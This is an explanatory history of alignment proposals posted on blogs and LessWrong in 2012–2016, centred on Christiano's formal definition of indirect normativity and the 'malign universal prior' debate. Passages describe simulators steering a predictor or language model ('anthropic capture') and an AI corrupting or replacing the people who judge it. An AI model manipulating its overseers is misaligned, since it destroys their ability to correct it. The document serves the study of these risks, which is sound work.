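# Alignment proposals published on blogs by unaffiliated researchers, 2012–2016

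## The people, the venues and the problem in 2012

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue goals people can accept. In 2012 the field was tiny, and three research groups employed most of the people who worked in it for a living. Much of the thinking happened outside those groups, on personal blogs, email lists and the discussion site LessWrong. Over the next four years, writers with no research post at the groups used these venues to publish several proposals for giving a powerful AI acceptable goals. Paul Christiano, a graduate student, posted a formal definition of such a goal on a personal blog in April 2012. Later posts defined agents that learn what people value, or that seek a person's approval for each action instead of pursuing an outcome. The established groups adopted some of these ideas and rejected others.

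### The missing utility function

Most people in the field pictured a powerful AI as an expected-utility maximizer. Such an agent has a utility function U, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and beliefs about what each action would lead to. It scores an action a by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome o by its probability given a and adding up the results (Σ P(o | a) · U(o)), then takes the action with the highest score.

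Luke Muehlhauser, who had just become executive director of the Singularity Institute in California, wrote a list of open problems for LessWrong readers, *So You Want to Save the World* (2011). He argued that the actions of an AI without a utility function are hard to predict, so nobody can tell beforehand whether they will be friendly. He added briefly that some designs without a utility function might still turn out to be predictably friendly. Several later proposals fall under this exception.

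The difficulty was choosing U. A maximizer gives no weight to anything its function leaves out, and the field's standard example was a machine that values only paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page on the alignment wiki Arbital, stresses that such a machine makes no mistake in reasoning. It follows whatever plan yields the most paperclips, and a moral argument gives it no reason to stop.

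Writing down human values looked hopeless too. According to the Arbital page, if the Ancient Greeks had programmed a superintelligence, they might have told it to promote glorious deaths in battle. A modern programmer who put in liberal democratic values would probably want to revise the wording after more discussion, but the first version could remain in place for a million years. Telling the machine to do what is right does not help either, because a program needs a question it can compute and the word "right" does not supply one.

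The Singularity Institute also thought the time for corrections might be short. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) warned that once machines outdid humans at designing AI, they could improve themselves repeatedly and quickly become vastly more intelligent. On that view, someone had to have an acceptable goal ready before the process started.

### Three ideas the proposals built on

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, had offered an answer in 2004 called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had reflected longer. Arbital gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from a refrigerator that holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you guess that your friend would ask for it if they knew what you know. Yudkowsky's version extrapolates what a person would want if they knew more facts, had considered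 more arguments and understood themselves better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity, which means specifying an AI's goal by describing a process that would work out what is good, instead of listing what is good.

CEV was a description in English, though, and far from something a programmer could write as code. For example, the process has to let good arguments change a person's mind, but flashing patterns that hijack the brain might also change it. Someone has to specify, in terms a machine can apply, which changes count.

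The second idea is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. It assigns probabilities to all computable hypotheses before any evidence comes in, and it favours the simple ones. Treat each hypothesis as a computer program that prints out a stream of observations. A program that is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^-ℓ, which is the chance of producing exactly that program by flipping a fair coin for every bit. A 10-bit program therefore gets 1/1024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. The prior probability of seeing the data x is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with x:

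M(x) = Σ 2^-ℓ(p), over every program p whose output starts with x.

No program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total from exceeding 1. Learning means discarding the programs that predicted wrongly and rescaling the rest. No computer can calculate M exactly, because no general method can tell which programs will ever print anything. But M has an exact definition, which attracted people who wanted to define a goal first and worry about computing it later.

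It also has a known weakness. Vanessa Kosoy, a software engineer who took up alignment research around 2015, described it years afterwards to Daniel Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. An agent of this type has to predict its own sense data, so its hypotheses must include both the laws of physics and rules that translate physics into, say, the pixels of its camera. If someone throws a towel over the camera, all the pixels go black. A physicist would at once discard the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until that happens and then a constant of nature changes. But it is only slightly longer than the hypothesis that ordinary physics continues to hold when both are written in terms of pixels, so it keeps a substantial share of the probability.

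The third idea, updateless decision theory (UDT), came from LessWrong itself, where the independent researcher Wei Dai proposed it in 2009. An ordinary agent observes something, updates its beliefs, and then picks the best act. A UDT agent instead works out which policy would have been best to adopt before it observed anything, then does what that policy prescribes for its current situation.

The two give different answers to counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in the same year. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails. An agent that updates on this sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. Before the toss, however, the policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing, so the UDT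 agent pays. This matters for machines that can rewrite their own code, because an agent that expects to regret its future choices has a motive to alter itself, while one that already follows the best policy does not.

### The core network

Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and it took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013. In an update to supporters, the Singularity Institute (2011) reported seven staff, a payroll of about $350,000 a year and roughly $500,000 in the bank. Several of them had little time for research. Yudkowsky and Anna Salamon were building a curriculum for a separate organisation that would teach rationality, while others looked after the website, the donors and the annual conference.

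Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford was the closest ally. Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute was writing one paper with Bostrom and another with Stuart Armstrong, also of FHI. The wider circle was also small. For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom polled attendees at an FHI conference on machine intelligence and received 35 responses, a response rate of about 41 percent, which implies that around 85 people attended. The third group, Marcus Hutter's at the Australian National University (ANU), was more conventionally academic. Hutter had combined the universal prior with expected-reward maximization in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent.

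According to a comment written on the institute's behalf under the 2011 update, the technical work was done by "a small group mostly at the Singularity Institute and FHI". The institute wanted to change that by publishing a list of open problems for outsiders to work on.

The Singularity Institute already had some loosely affiliated people. Salamon recruited visiting fellows through LessWrong with *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, which promised room, board and, where needed, airfare, but no other stipend. According to *The Singularity Institute is expanding its research program*, research associates drew no salary, though the institute might cover their travel to a conference where they presented relevant work. The institute counted their work as part of its research. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012) lists a LessWrong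 post, "A model of UDT with a halting oracle", among the month's unpublished research, under the associates' contributions. Whether unpaid associates belonged to the network is a matter of judgment.

### Blogs, LessWrong and email

The institute had close ties to LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in February 2009. By 2011 the institute was claiming more than 100,000 unique visitors a month for the site. In its strategic plan that year, it treated LessWrong as a place to recruit supporters and solve research problems together, and cited the site's earlier progress on decision theory as the model. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the institute's description of LessWrong as a key venue for recruitment. An outsider could therefore reach the people most likely to care about a proposal by posting it there, without needing an introduction.

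Christiano published *A formalization of indirect normativity* on a personal blog, Ordinary Ideas, on 21 April 2012. At another user's request, Christiano then posted a short notice on LessWrong, where readers could debate the essay. Some of the same conversations also took place on closed email lists, so it is hard to say who thought of what first.

The main advantage of a blog was speed. The institute admitted in its December 2011 report that most of its research took one to three years to reach a published paper, if it ever did, whereas a blog post could go up as soon as it was written. A post could also be openly unfinished. Christiano introduced the 2012 essay by saying that it was not an adequate solution to the problem, an admission that journal referees would have been unlikely to accept. Readers could object in the public comments, where the author might reply and others could follow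 the discussion.

MIRI eventually adopted some of these habits. Results from its early workshops had been slow to appear, even as drafts, so in December 2013 it had participants write up their findings during the workshop and in the days just after. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013) presented seven short pieces in "quick and somewhat dirty form".

Blog posts could serve the same purpose as papers. When Sam Eisenstat organised a small reading workshop in February 2015, the announcement, *MIRIxUW workshop* (2015), listed a LessWrong post first, Benja Fallenstein's 2012 model of UDT. Four people attended, and Eisenstat (2015) wrote in *MIRIxUW workshop report* that they discussed the post alongside a 2014 paper by Christiano and a 2012 text by Abram Demski on assigning probabilities to logical statements.

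But blog posts had no referees, and no editor could make an author answer a good objection. Posts also carried little weight with academics, which troubled the institute's staff. According to notes of a February 2011 conversation (Open Philanthropy, 2011), staff said they were trying to get papers into academic venues for prestige and contact with other intellectuals.

One commenter on the LessWrong thread *Best career models for doing research?* complained that people there tended to underestimate how much prior work existed, and that most were unaware of the progress in statistical machine learning. If this one person's impression was right, an author could expect readers to raise sharp objections on decision theory and logic but to say much less of substance about how anybody would train the proposed system.

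### How far outside the outsiders were

Christiano, Dai, Nesov, Kosoy, Demski and Vladimir Slepnev did most of the outside work. The table gives their occupations and their contacts with the core network, mainly from the participant lists in MIRI's *Research Workshops*. Workshops are only one kind of tie, so a person with a dash in the table may have had others.

| Contributor | Occupation | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016–2017 |
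|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | PhD student, UC Berkeley; OpenAI from 2017 | Published the April essay, written mostly as a visitor at FHI; MIRI workshop in November | MIRI workshops in April (planned), September and December | MIRI workshop in May | – | MIRI workshops in August 2016 and November 2017 |
| Wei Dai | Independent | – | MIRI workshop in September | – | – | MIRI workshop in November 2017 |
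| Vladimir Slepnev | Google | – | MIRI workshop in September | – | – | – |
| Vladimir Nesov | Writer on LessWrong | – | – | – | – | – |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Software engineer, at Metaqube in 2015; later also a MIRI research associate | – | – | – | MIRI workshop in May | – |
| Abram Demski | University of Southern California, then MIRI | – | MIRI workshop in July | – | MIRI workshop in June | MIRI workshop in November 2016; on MIRI's staff by November 2017 |

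Christiano is hard to classify as either an insider or an outsider. The 2012 essay appeared on the personal blog of a student with no job at any of the three groups. Yet Christiano wrote most of it while visiting Bostrom's institute, and "indirect normativity" was Bostrom's term. Less than seven months after publication, Christiano spent a week at MIRI's first research workshop. According to MIRI (2013), the four participants were Yudkowsky, Christiano and two Google employees. They showed that careful use of probabilities avoids many of the classical paradoxes of self-reference in logic. MIRI's *Upcoming Talks at Harvard and MIT* (2013), which announced Christiano's October talk at Harvard on the same subject, introduced him as a "MIRI workshop participant".

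Those workshops also show how much the core network relied on people it did not employ. Yudkowsky was the only MIRI employee among the four participants in November 2012 and among the eleven in September 2013. At the September workshop, Christiano, Dai and Slepnev were all in Berkeley for a week to work on decision theory, and the group made some progress towards formalizing UDT. Some guests later joined MIRI's staff. Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire and Nate Soares appear on the early participant lists under other employers and on later ones under MIRI, and Demski also went from guest to staff.

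Kosoy and Nesov had weaker ties to MIRI. Kosoy had a career in software and is first listed at a MIRI workshop in May 2015. That year, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a small research forum, was also publishing work by outside researchers. Nesov is not on any of the workshop lists.

Funding also complicates the question of who was unaffiliated. Open Philanthropy still recorded Christiano as a PhD student in Berkeley's theory group in *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015), but by then he was producing alignment research at a rate few hobbyists could match. The index page of his second blog, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, lists 41 posts on topics including approval-directed agents, imitation and reward design. According to the page, a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a charity outside the core network, supported the work.

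## Christiano's formal definition of indirect normativity, 2011–2012

In the April 2012 essay, Christiano tried to specify a complete goal for a powerful AI. He defined a calculation in which one particular person, with almost unlimited time and computing power, works out how well things have gone and reports a number. The AI's goal is to maximize that number, rather than to promote a list of good things set out in the essay.

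In the notice to LessWrong readers, Christiano gave a practical reason for this approach. People might want more philosophical insight before they commit to any definition of human values. But he thought that while a catastrophe threatens, they do better to concentrate on avoiding death and leave the philosophy to the person in the calculation, who would have more time for it.

### From a person to a number

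The definition starts with data about a real person. A volunteer sits in a closed room, and a log records everything that reaches them, such as text on a screen, and everything they type in response. The room keeps out influences that the log would miss. Bostrom later called this part the "crypt". Christiano came to think the room had never really been necessary, but it makes the idea easy to state.

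The next part of the definition is a mathematical stand-in for the volunteer, which Christiano later described as the simplest model consistent with the person's observed behaviour. As in the universal prior, "simplest" means the shortest computer program that produces the logged outputs from the logged inputs. The definition only has to specify this program uniquely, much as "the googolth prime number" specifies a number nobody has written down. Nobody has to find the program or understand how the brain works.

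A slightly wrong model of a person might behave nothing like the person. Christiano thought this sensitivity, though an obvious worry, made people easier to specify, because the log quickly rules out models whose small errors lead to visibly wrong behaviour.

The definition then places the model in a hypothetical environment, a second program that gives the simulated person a safe place to work, an enormously powerful computer and as much time as they want. They could study, consult copies of themselves, or build and test AI systems inside the simulation. Christiano called this part "explicit" extrapolation. Unlike coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which leaves open what knowing more and reflecting longer would involve, it specifies a person and an environment, so the question of what that person does there has a definite answer even if nobody knows it.

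At the end, the person returns a number. Write xₜ for the t-th input in the log, yₜ for the person's response to it, and E for the environment. The definition then has three parts:

H = the shortest program that outputs yₜ when given x₁, …, xₜ, for every t in the log

u = the number that H returns at the end of its stay in E

π* = the policy π with the highest expected value of u, given that the AI follows π

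The last line looks odd because H and E are fixed, so u is a fixed number too, like the thousandth digit of pi, and it is not obvious how an AI could raise it. The answer relies on reasoning in the style of updateless decision theory (UDT). The simulated person has a computer powerful enough to work out what the AI does, and can base u on that. The person might return 0.9 if the AI's policy leads to a flourishing world and 0 if it leads to a universe of paperclips. The AI does not know u in advance, but it can reason that u will be higher if it behaves well. In a simpler variant, the person returns a whole utility function over outcomes and the AI maximizes that. Readers on LessWrong argued about whether the first version gives the AI improper influence over the person judging it.

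### Reasoning about a process that nobody runs

Running H faithfully inside E could require more computation than the physical universe can supply, but the AI does not have to do this, because an expected-utility maximizer needs only probabilities for the result. As one LessWrong reader pointed out, an AI that starts on weak hardware can be given the instruction to follow whatever a certain program would eventually output from the start. The AI makes rough guesses about the output at first and refines them as it becomes more capable.

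People can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner without working out any moves. Similarly, an AI that knows a little about human beings could conclude, without running the calculation, that the person in it would almost certainly give a low score to a world full of torture.

The AI's uncertainty about harder questions should make it careful. Suppose it thinks the person would end up favouring one kind of future with probability 0.7 and an incompatible kind with probability 0.3. If it builds the first kind at once, and a wrong guess is worth nothing, its expected score is 0.7. If it keeps both options open until it knows more, and this loses 5 percent of the value, its expected score is 0.95. So it waits, and meanwhile it has a reason to protect people and learn from them, since living people are its best evidence about what H would do.

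Christiano later summarized the underlying idea in *Indirect decision theory*, written for the AI control blog. The utility U(w) of a possible world w is the rating a person would give it after an idealized reflection. An AI that is unsure what the reflection would conclude should behave sensibly given that uncertainty.

The argument assumes that the AI is smart enough to understand the definition's purpose. The hope, according to a comment in the LessWrong thread, was that people can reason about the process's outputs, so an AI as smart as people can too. An AI that optimized strongly before it reached that level would lack this protection. The argument also assumes that H is a person.

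### When the shortest program is not a person

Four months before the essay, *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had explained why H might be something else. The post concerns attempts to define a human as the shortest program that fits some data. If the universe runs on simple deterministic laws, a short program can generate all of it, including the volunteer. With added directions for finding the volunteer's keyboard, that program reproduces the log perfectly. It may be far shorter than a description of the volunteer's brain, because the brain is the result of billions of years of complicated history, which the program generates without any added length.

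This program predicts well, but it is useless for the definition because it replays the history of the universe. The next step is to give H new inputs from the hypothetical environment and see how the person responds, and the program has no natural way to accept them. It may keep reporting what happened next at that keyboard. As Christiano observed, we would then have learned nothing about the human alone.

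The second, worse hazard is that the shortest program might describe a universe whose inhabitants have far greater resources than we do and are simulating the volunteer. They could work out what the volunteer will type and change the volunteer's surroundings without anyone inside the simulation noticing. If they know that somebody is using the log to define a person, they could choose what that definition yields.

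Some invented program lengths show how this plays out. All three programs in the table reproduce the log exactly.

| Program | Contents | Length | Weight, compared with the second row |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person alone | A description of the volunteer's brain | 10,000 bits | 2^-8,900 |
| Our universe | Laws and starting conditions (600 bits), directions to the keyboard (500 bits) | 1,100 bits | 1 |
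| The simulators' universe | Laws and starting conditions (550 bits), directions to a signal the simulators control (500 bits) | 1,050 bits | 2^50, about 10^15 |

Each program has a weight of 2^-length, so only differences in length affect the comparison. The program the definition was meant to find is effectively ruled out, because a human brain has some hundred trillion connections and the program's true length would be vastly greater than 10,000 bits. Of the other two, the simulators' program is 50 bits shorter, which favors it by about a million billion to one. If it were 100 bits longer, the odds would reverse. Nobody can estimate the lengths of such programs to anywhere near 50 bits.

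The lengths also depend on the programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) discusses this problem from a philosophical perspective. Each choice of universal machine gives a different prior and so different predictions. In the example, a language that shortened one program by 100 bits relative to the other would be enough to change the winner. Defenders of the prior reply that the different versions converge as data accumulate. This does little to help the 2012 definition, which uses a finite log to make predictions about an environment the volunteer has never been in, so no observations from that environment are ever available to correct a wrong model.

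### The argument that the universal prior is malign

In 2016 Christiano turned the second hazard into a much more general argument about anyone who uses the universal prior to predict something important. Suppose that in 2020 somebody builds a camera, conditions the prior on the bits it has produced, and uses the predictions to make economically significant decisions. Which programs will dominate the conditioned prior?

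The honest program contains the laws of physics and directions for locating the camera. The directions are long because they have to specify one planet among all the planets, one device on it, and how to convert the state of its sensor into bits.

Christiano guessed that a Turing machine with only two to four internal states could produce a physics rich enough for life. If another universe with such simple laws ran for long enough, beings with goals may come to control most of it. They could discover that their laws are simple, which would mean that programs containing them have a high weight in the universal prior and that their universe's output affects the predictions of anyone who uses the prior. Some of them might want to exploit that influence.

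Although these beings cannot see which part of their universe a given program reads out, they can work out which read-out rules are simplest and write their message in the places those rules read. To compose the message, they study what kinds of civilization are likely to use the universal prior for important decisions, and reproduce the data such a civilization would be looking at. Their program keeps its weight as long as they reproduce the data correctly. They then change the prediction to suit themselves when an important decision depends on it.

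The simulators have an advantage because their program needs shorter directions to the camera. The honest program must specify this particular camera out of everything in the universe, while the simulators' program can omit that address because the beings inside it choose their targets by importance. For illustration, if specifying the camera directly takes 1,000 bits and specifying it as one of the important cases takes 300, the simulators save 700 bits and can use some of them to describe their own world. Christiano calls this saving the anthropic update.

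Counted this way, the beings' psychology adds few bits. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a civilization would adopt the plan adds only about 10. Christiano thought that, once the prior is doing anything interesting, the share of programs of this kind might plausibly exceed one in a million or one in a billion before the detailed data came in. Because each further bit of the camera's address is worth a factor of two, that share would give these programs a very large head start.

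The argument applies directly to the 2012 essay because such simulators would want to imitate important data, and a log that will define a superintelligence's goal is about as important as data can be. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, an early follow-up, uses a case close to Christiano's original one. A human thinks for a year in a sealed room, and someone asks a program based on the universal prior to predict what the human will say.

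One commenter in the LessWrong thread had already warned that an AI which treats its environment as a draw from the universal distribution may conclude that it lives in a simulation, and that the simulator may have perverse motives. The commenter expected a proper formulation of UDT to deal with this. This is plausible because a UDT agent chooses one policy for all its copies, and those outside any simulation have far more influence over the world. The best policy may therefore be to act as if it were outside, even if most of its copies are simulated.

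A later commenter on Christiano's argument explained why that does not protect an AI that is still learning its utility function. If an AI learns values by watching people, a simulator could persuade it that the creatures it sees only look like humans and really have the simulator's values. The AI cannot dismiss this possibility as irrelevant to its values, because it does not yet know what they are. Another commenter suggested that the AI could refuse to consider simulation hypotheses, but withdrew the suggestion after realizing that someone would first have to define them formally. The same objection applies to the 2012 definition, because the AI has to work out who H is before it knows what it wants.

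### Can the simulators control anything?

The longest dispute was over whether the beings could control what their universe outputs. In a standard formal version of the prior, a machine has work tapes, where it does its calculations, and a separate output tape that it can write on but never read. So creatures who live on the work tapes can never observe the output or learn which of their actions influence it.

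One critic considered a small machine whose output behaviour depends on 80 instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. The simulation's inhabitants would have no evidence favouring any of the 3^80 possibilities, about 10^38, and a conspicuous beacon in their world would have no special connection to the output. The critic also doubted that they would risk tampering with the output. If their simulation continues only while it matches the real data, a civilization that interferes with the match is likely to end its own existence, and most of its members would vote to leave everything alone.

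Christiano replied that the honest program faces the same difficulty. None of those 3^80 simple rules reads off the pixels of a camera on Earth either. To do that, the machine needs many additional instructions, and the right comparison is between all the ways of adding them. For illustration, Christiano supposed that a share of 2^-1000 of the possible additions would report on one particular old camera, while 2^-600 would report on the most energetic events in the universe. An advanced civilization could arrange those events to carry a message, and could easily write the same message in many other places at once. On these figures, the simulators' channel is 2^400 times as likely as the camera. But the figures are guesses, and without real ones it is hard to answer the critic's objection that every step of the story needs a few extra bits.

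*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) developed the argument with examples and became the usual starting point for later discussion. "Solomonoff prior" is a common name for the universal prior, after its inventor. A review of Xu's post raised a different difficulty for the simulators. With enough data, the universal prior predicts as well as the best computable method in every computable world. Programs lose weight each time they make a false prediction, so no simulator can distort the forecasts for long.

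The reviewer saw that the guarantee applies only when the world that produces the data is computable. If people act on the forecasts of an uncomputable predictor, their world is not computable, and the guarantee does not cover it. The reviewer concluded that malignity depends on how people use the prior as well as on the prior itself. Even where the guarantee applies, it permits occasional errors, and a simulator could achieve its aim with a single error at a decisive moment.

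The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) took the computability objection further in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, pointing out that no program can calculate the universal prior. The simulators live inside programs, so they cannot use the prior themselves or simulate anyone who does. It is then unclear what it could mean for them to search for universes in which someone uses it. Perhaps they could target people who use an approximation, but then the argument is about that approximation, and someone has to show that it has the same problem.

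### Is the universal prior to blame?

Vanessa Kosoy thought the problem extended well beyond the universal prior. According to Kosoy, an agent is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, can reason about which simulators probably exist, and states its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations. Philosophers would call the last feature Cartesian, and it also causes the problem with the towel over the camera. A Cartesian agent has to explain why its observations come from this robot and not from a stone or a passerby. Simulators interested in powerful decision-makers would be a neat explanation, which ordinary physics doesn't provide.

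One participant found it hard to imagine believing any such argument with more than 95 percent confidence, and suggested training an AI to avoid this kind of speculation or to stop and ask for help when it comes up. Kosoy doubted this would work, because an AI that stops at the slightest doubt would never do anything, and one that tolerates some doubt would still accept the simulation hypotheses, since a Cartesian agent assigns them overwhelming odds.

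David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, held that the argument depends little on the universal prior and that a more general argument about simulations can replace it. A sceptical commenter agreed that this version was no weaker than the original, reasoning that nobody had turned the original into rigorous mathematics.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also raises this worry about language models. It considers a model that predicts how some text or record will continue. If the model treats its training data as the product of a simulation, it may predict that the simulators are about to alter the world, which gives whoever runs such simulations a way to steer its output. The paper calls this "anthropic capture" and describes two ways it could happen. The model might assign a high probability to the simulation hypothesis from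 the start, or users might give it a premise so unlikely that a simulation becomes the best explanation. Asking for the result of a thousand years of undisturbed human thought could cause the second problem.

The accounting became more explicit in 2025. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, calls the predictor's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria, and quotes a comparison by Wei Dai. Let K stand for the length of the shortest description of something, and suppose for simplicity that both universes have the same laws. The two programs then have these lengths:

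Real planet: K(laws) + K(Predictoria's starting conditions) + K(directions to the planet)

Simulated planet: K(laws) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions) + K(directions to the simulation)

No part of the second line is obviously longer. The program needs no extra code for the simulations, since they arise as Adversaria develops. If Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, each with about the weight of the real planet, together they outweigh it by a trillion to one. Dai added that this works only if civilizations at our stage fairly often go on to run such simulations. Successful predictions by ordinary physics don't necessarily reduce this advantage, because the simulators can stop a simulation once they have interfered with it and start another from an untouched copy of history.

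Wyeth had previously rejected the argument and now accepted part of it. The universal prior does not take into account that whoever uses it must be running on a computer somewhere in the world. It treats the observations as equally likely to have come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. It therefore assigns a low probability to being used by a decision-maker, which Adversaria can exploit. The argument's success depends on whether the laws of Adversaria take more bits to describe than the predictor's location, and Wyeth could not tell.

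For the simulators to succeed, life also has to arise early in their universe, because a very late date takes many bits to specify. They must have a lot of computing power and care a great deal about influencing universes they can never visit, and they may have to coordinate with rivals who have the same plan. They also need to choose a moment to interfere, and moments with short descriptions become rarer over time. A predictor that keeps seeing normal physics should therefore eventually expect less interference, though this could take a very long time. Wyeth guessed that the prior is probably not malign in practice and was unsure whether the question is relevant to alignment.

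Nobody has settled the matter. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index last updated in February 2026, lists posts with titles as different as "Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign" and "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." Everyone in the debate is comparing the lengths of programs that no one has written. That uncertainty is a serious problem for the 2012 definition, because the purpose of a formal definition was to know what one was asking for.

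### Christiano's verdict and the later versions

Christiano never recommended building the system. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without caveats or restrictions and the results would not obviously be terrible. The paperclip maximizer and the literal wishes of the Ancient Greeks both fail to meet this low standard. The notice on LessWrong warned that nobody would want to run an AI with these values. The advantage of a precise goal was that critics could say concretely what was wrong with it.

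In a discussion of a newer proposal, *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart*, a commenter preferred Christiano's 2012 design because it assumed less about what moral claims mean. The person in the calculation can settle that question along with other ethical ones.

Christiano's later work moved in two directions. *Indirect decision theory* applies the reflective judgement to actions instead of worlds. U′(a) is the rating a person would give the action a after idealized reflection, and the AI takes the action with the highest expected U′. The programmers do not have to choose a decision theory or a prior beforehand, because the reflection covers those questions too. Christiano also thought actions might be easier to judge. A possible world is so vast that a person evaluating one might have to think long enough to become somebody quite different. Judging an action well enough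 to guide the AI takes only as much wisdom as the AI has, since a consequence the AI cannot foresee could not have changed its choice.

The other change, some years later, replaced the hypothetical deliberation with a real one. Real people would have the safety and the time to deliberate however they liked. Much later, they would review everything the AI had done and score it between −1 and 1, with 0 for a history in which nothing of moral importance happens. Even without information about what they will eventually want, a competent AI can identify a good strategy, which is to keep them safe and then listen to them. Christiano expected this approach to be both safer and easier to implement than a formal definition of a hypothetical process. The approach needs no program H, so there is no shortest program for a simulator to imitate.

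But the AI now shares a world with its judges and could try to corrupt them. To prevent this, Christiano proposed also counting people's short-term preferences, such as not getting hurt in the next hour. For each short period, the people say what fraction of their values was lost as they changed. The AI's utility is the final score, which for simplicity runs from 0 to 1 in this version, multiplied by the fraction that remained in each period.

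Multiplying the hourly scores heavily penalizes corruption. If each hour of ordinary life reduces the value by one millionth, about 90 percent is left after 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years. But if the AI replaces someone with an obedient accomplice in a single hour, that hour scores 0 and so does the total. An average over the same period would barely change.

One reader asked whether the AI could gradually win over the judges through changes too small to notice. Christiano hoped that any tampering large enough to spoil the final verdict would get a score near 0 when it happened. That requires the people checking each step to understand whatever the AI understands about what it is doing to them. Christiano regarded this as the core of the safety problem and did not claim to have solved it. Another participant defended the hypothetical version because the AI cannot affect its judges.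 An AI that starts with a poor guess about them can correct itself later, but one that misguides real people may destroy the only source of correction.

Tamsin Leake used the hypothetical approach in QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), a scheme she developed in 2022 and 2023. A person receives a file containing a question and, after a fixed interval such as a day, saves a file containing an answer. The formal definition locates both files within hypotheses about the whole universe and specifies the answer as what the person would have saved if the question file had been different. One answer can serve as the next question, so a single recorded day is enough to define a deliberation of any length. QACI avoids the first hazard of 2011 because its hypotheses are meant to be programs that consist of a universe plus directions for locating the files. The second hazard remains because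 the definition still weights universes by their simplicity, and some simple universes may contain simulators who want to control the answer.

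## Objections in the LessWrong comment threads, 2012–2013

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, had asked Christiano to bring the essay to the site. One reader was delighted that the field finally had a viable approach to Friendly AI, then the usual name for an AI with acceptable goals. Others started looking for ways the approach could fail.

### How capable the person must be

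A commenter worried that the scheme works only if the volunteer is above some minimum intelligence. A village fool would presumably fail, and it was unclear how anyone could be confident that a reasonably intelligent person would pass.

The programmers choose the volunteer, though. With the time and computing power described in the essay, this person only has to recognize improvements in their own thinking and build on them, even if they can't solve ethics at the start.

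But more time also gives the person more chances to make an irreversible mistake, such as handing the computer over to a badly designed AI. If the risk is one in a thousand each year, the person has a 99 percent chance of getting through ten years without such a mistake, but less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 5,000. A long deliberation therefore needs someone who makes the process safer over time, and a highly intelligent person won't necessarily do that.

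In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter thought the requirement was mainly about knowledge. People would have to do enough thinking beforehand for the participants to start with a critical set of considerations, from which they could work out the rest, but a full theory of human value might not be necessary. Someone replied that this was an "almost fully general counterargument", since we can hand any problem to wiser versions of ourselves.

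### Postponing the problem

A LessWrong user called Mitchell thought the central mistake was leaving the problem to imaginary researchers on imaginary hardware, when people might as well try to solve it here and now. Mitchell compared this to responding to global warming by founding a lunar city whose inhabitants would study global warming. Mitchell also called the scenario "wacky", and Christiano asked for a more precise objection.

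Mitchell criticized Christiano's notice "Formalizing Value Extrapolation" at length in *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* and in the comments below it. Mitchell had admired coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) since 2006 and read it as a research programme with three steps. Researchers would use neuroscience to find out how human brains make choices, use decision theory to idealize that procedure by its own standards, and build the result into an AI. Mitchell complained that Christiano's notice, despite its title, left the first two steps to the simulated person and formalized only the handover.

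Mitchell illustrated direct work by imagining an AI that is friendly to *C. elegans*, a tiny roundworm. The designers would work out how a worm makes decisions, settle how to combine the interests of many worms, and then build the AI. Humans are far more complicated, but Mitchell saw no reason why they should need a fundamentally different method. Mitchell also expected that non-human AI would most likely exist before anyone could emulate a whole human brain on a computer.

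One commenter pointed out that nobody has to emulate a brain first, since Christiano's definition requires only the program most likely to have produced the log. Mitchell had predicted that an AI given this instruction would merely report that it needed a computer a billion times more powerful. The commenter thought an approximate answer would do, because people can make educated guesses about what they will think tomorrow, and a strong AI ought to be better at this than they are. The commenter was willing to switch to the direct approach if Mitchell found a viable way to pursue it, but at the time could see a viable way only for the indirect problem.

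This deals with the hardware, but Mitchell was right that the essay specifies who will answer the question of what people value without answering it, as Christiano intended. Whether that is a defect depends on how well the direct approach was going, and Mitchell's second step, idealizing a decision procedure by its own standards, was no closer to a formula than CEV had been in 2004.

The replier was too optimistic about one of the known difficulties, how to separate the human from the rest of the world, and expected clever tricks to solve it. The argument over shortest programs and simulators grew out of the same difficulty and was still going on in 2025.

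The Singularity Institute drew the same complaint as Christiano. *Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology*, another LessWrong post, tried to reconstruct the institute's plan and raised two major reservations. The larger one concerned the institute's assumptions about what kinds of things exist. The other was that the plan relied too much on outsourcing the design problems of Friendly AI.

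### The cost of working out the goal

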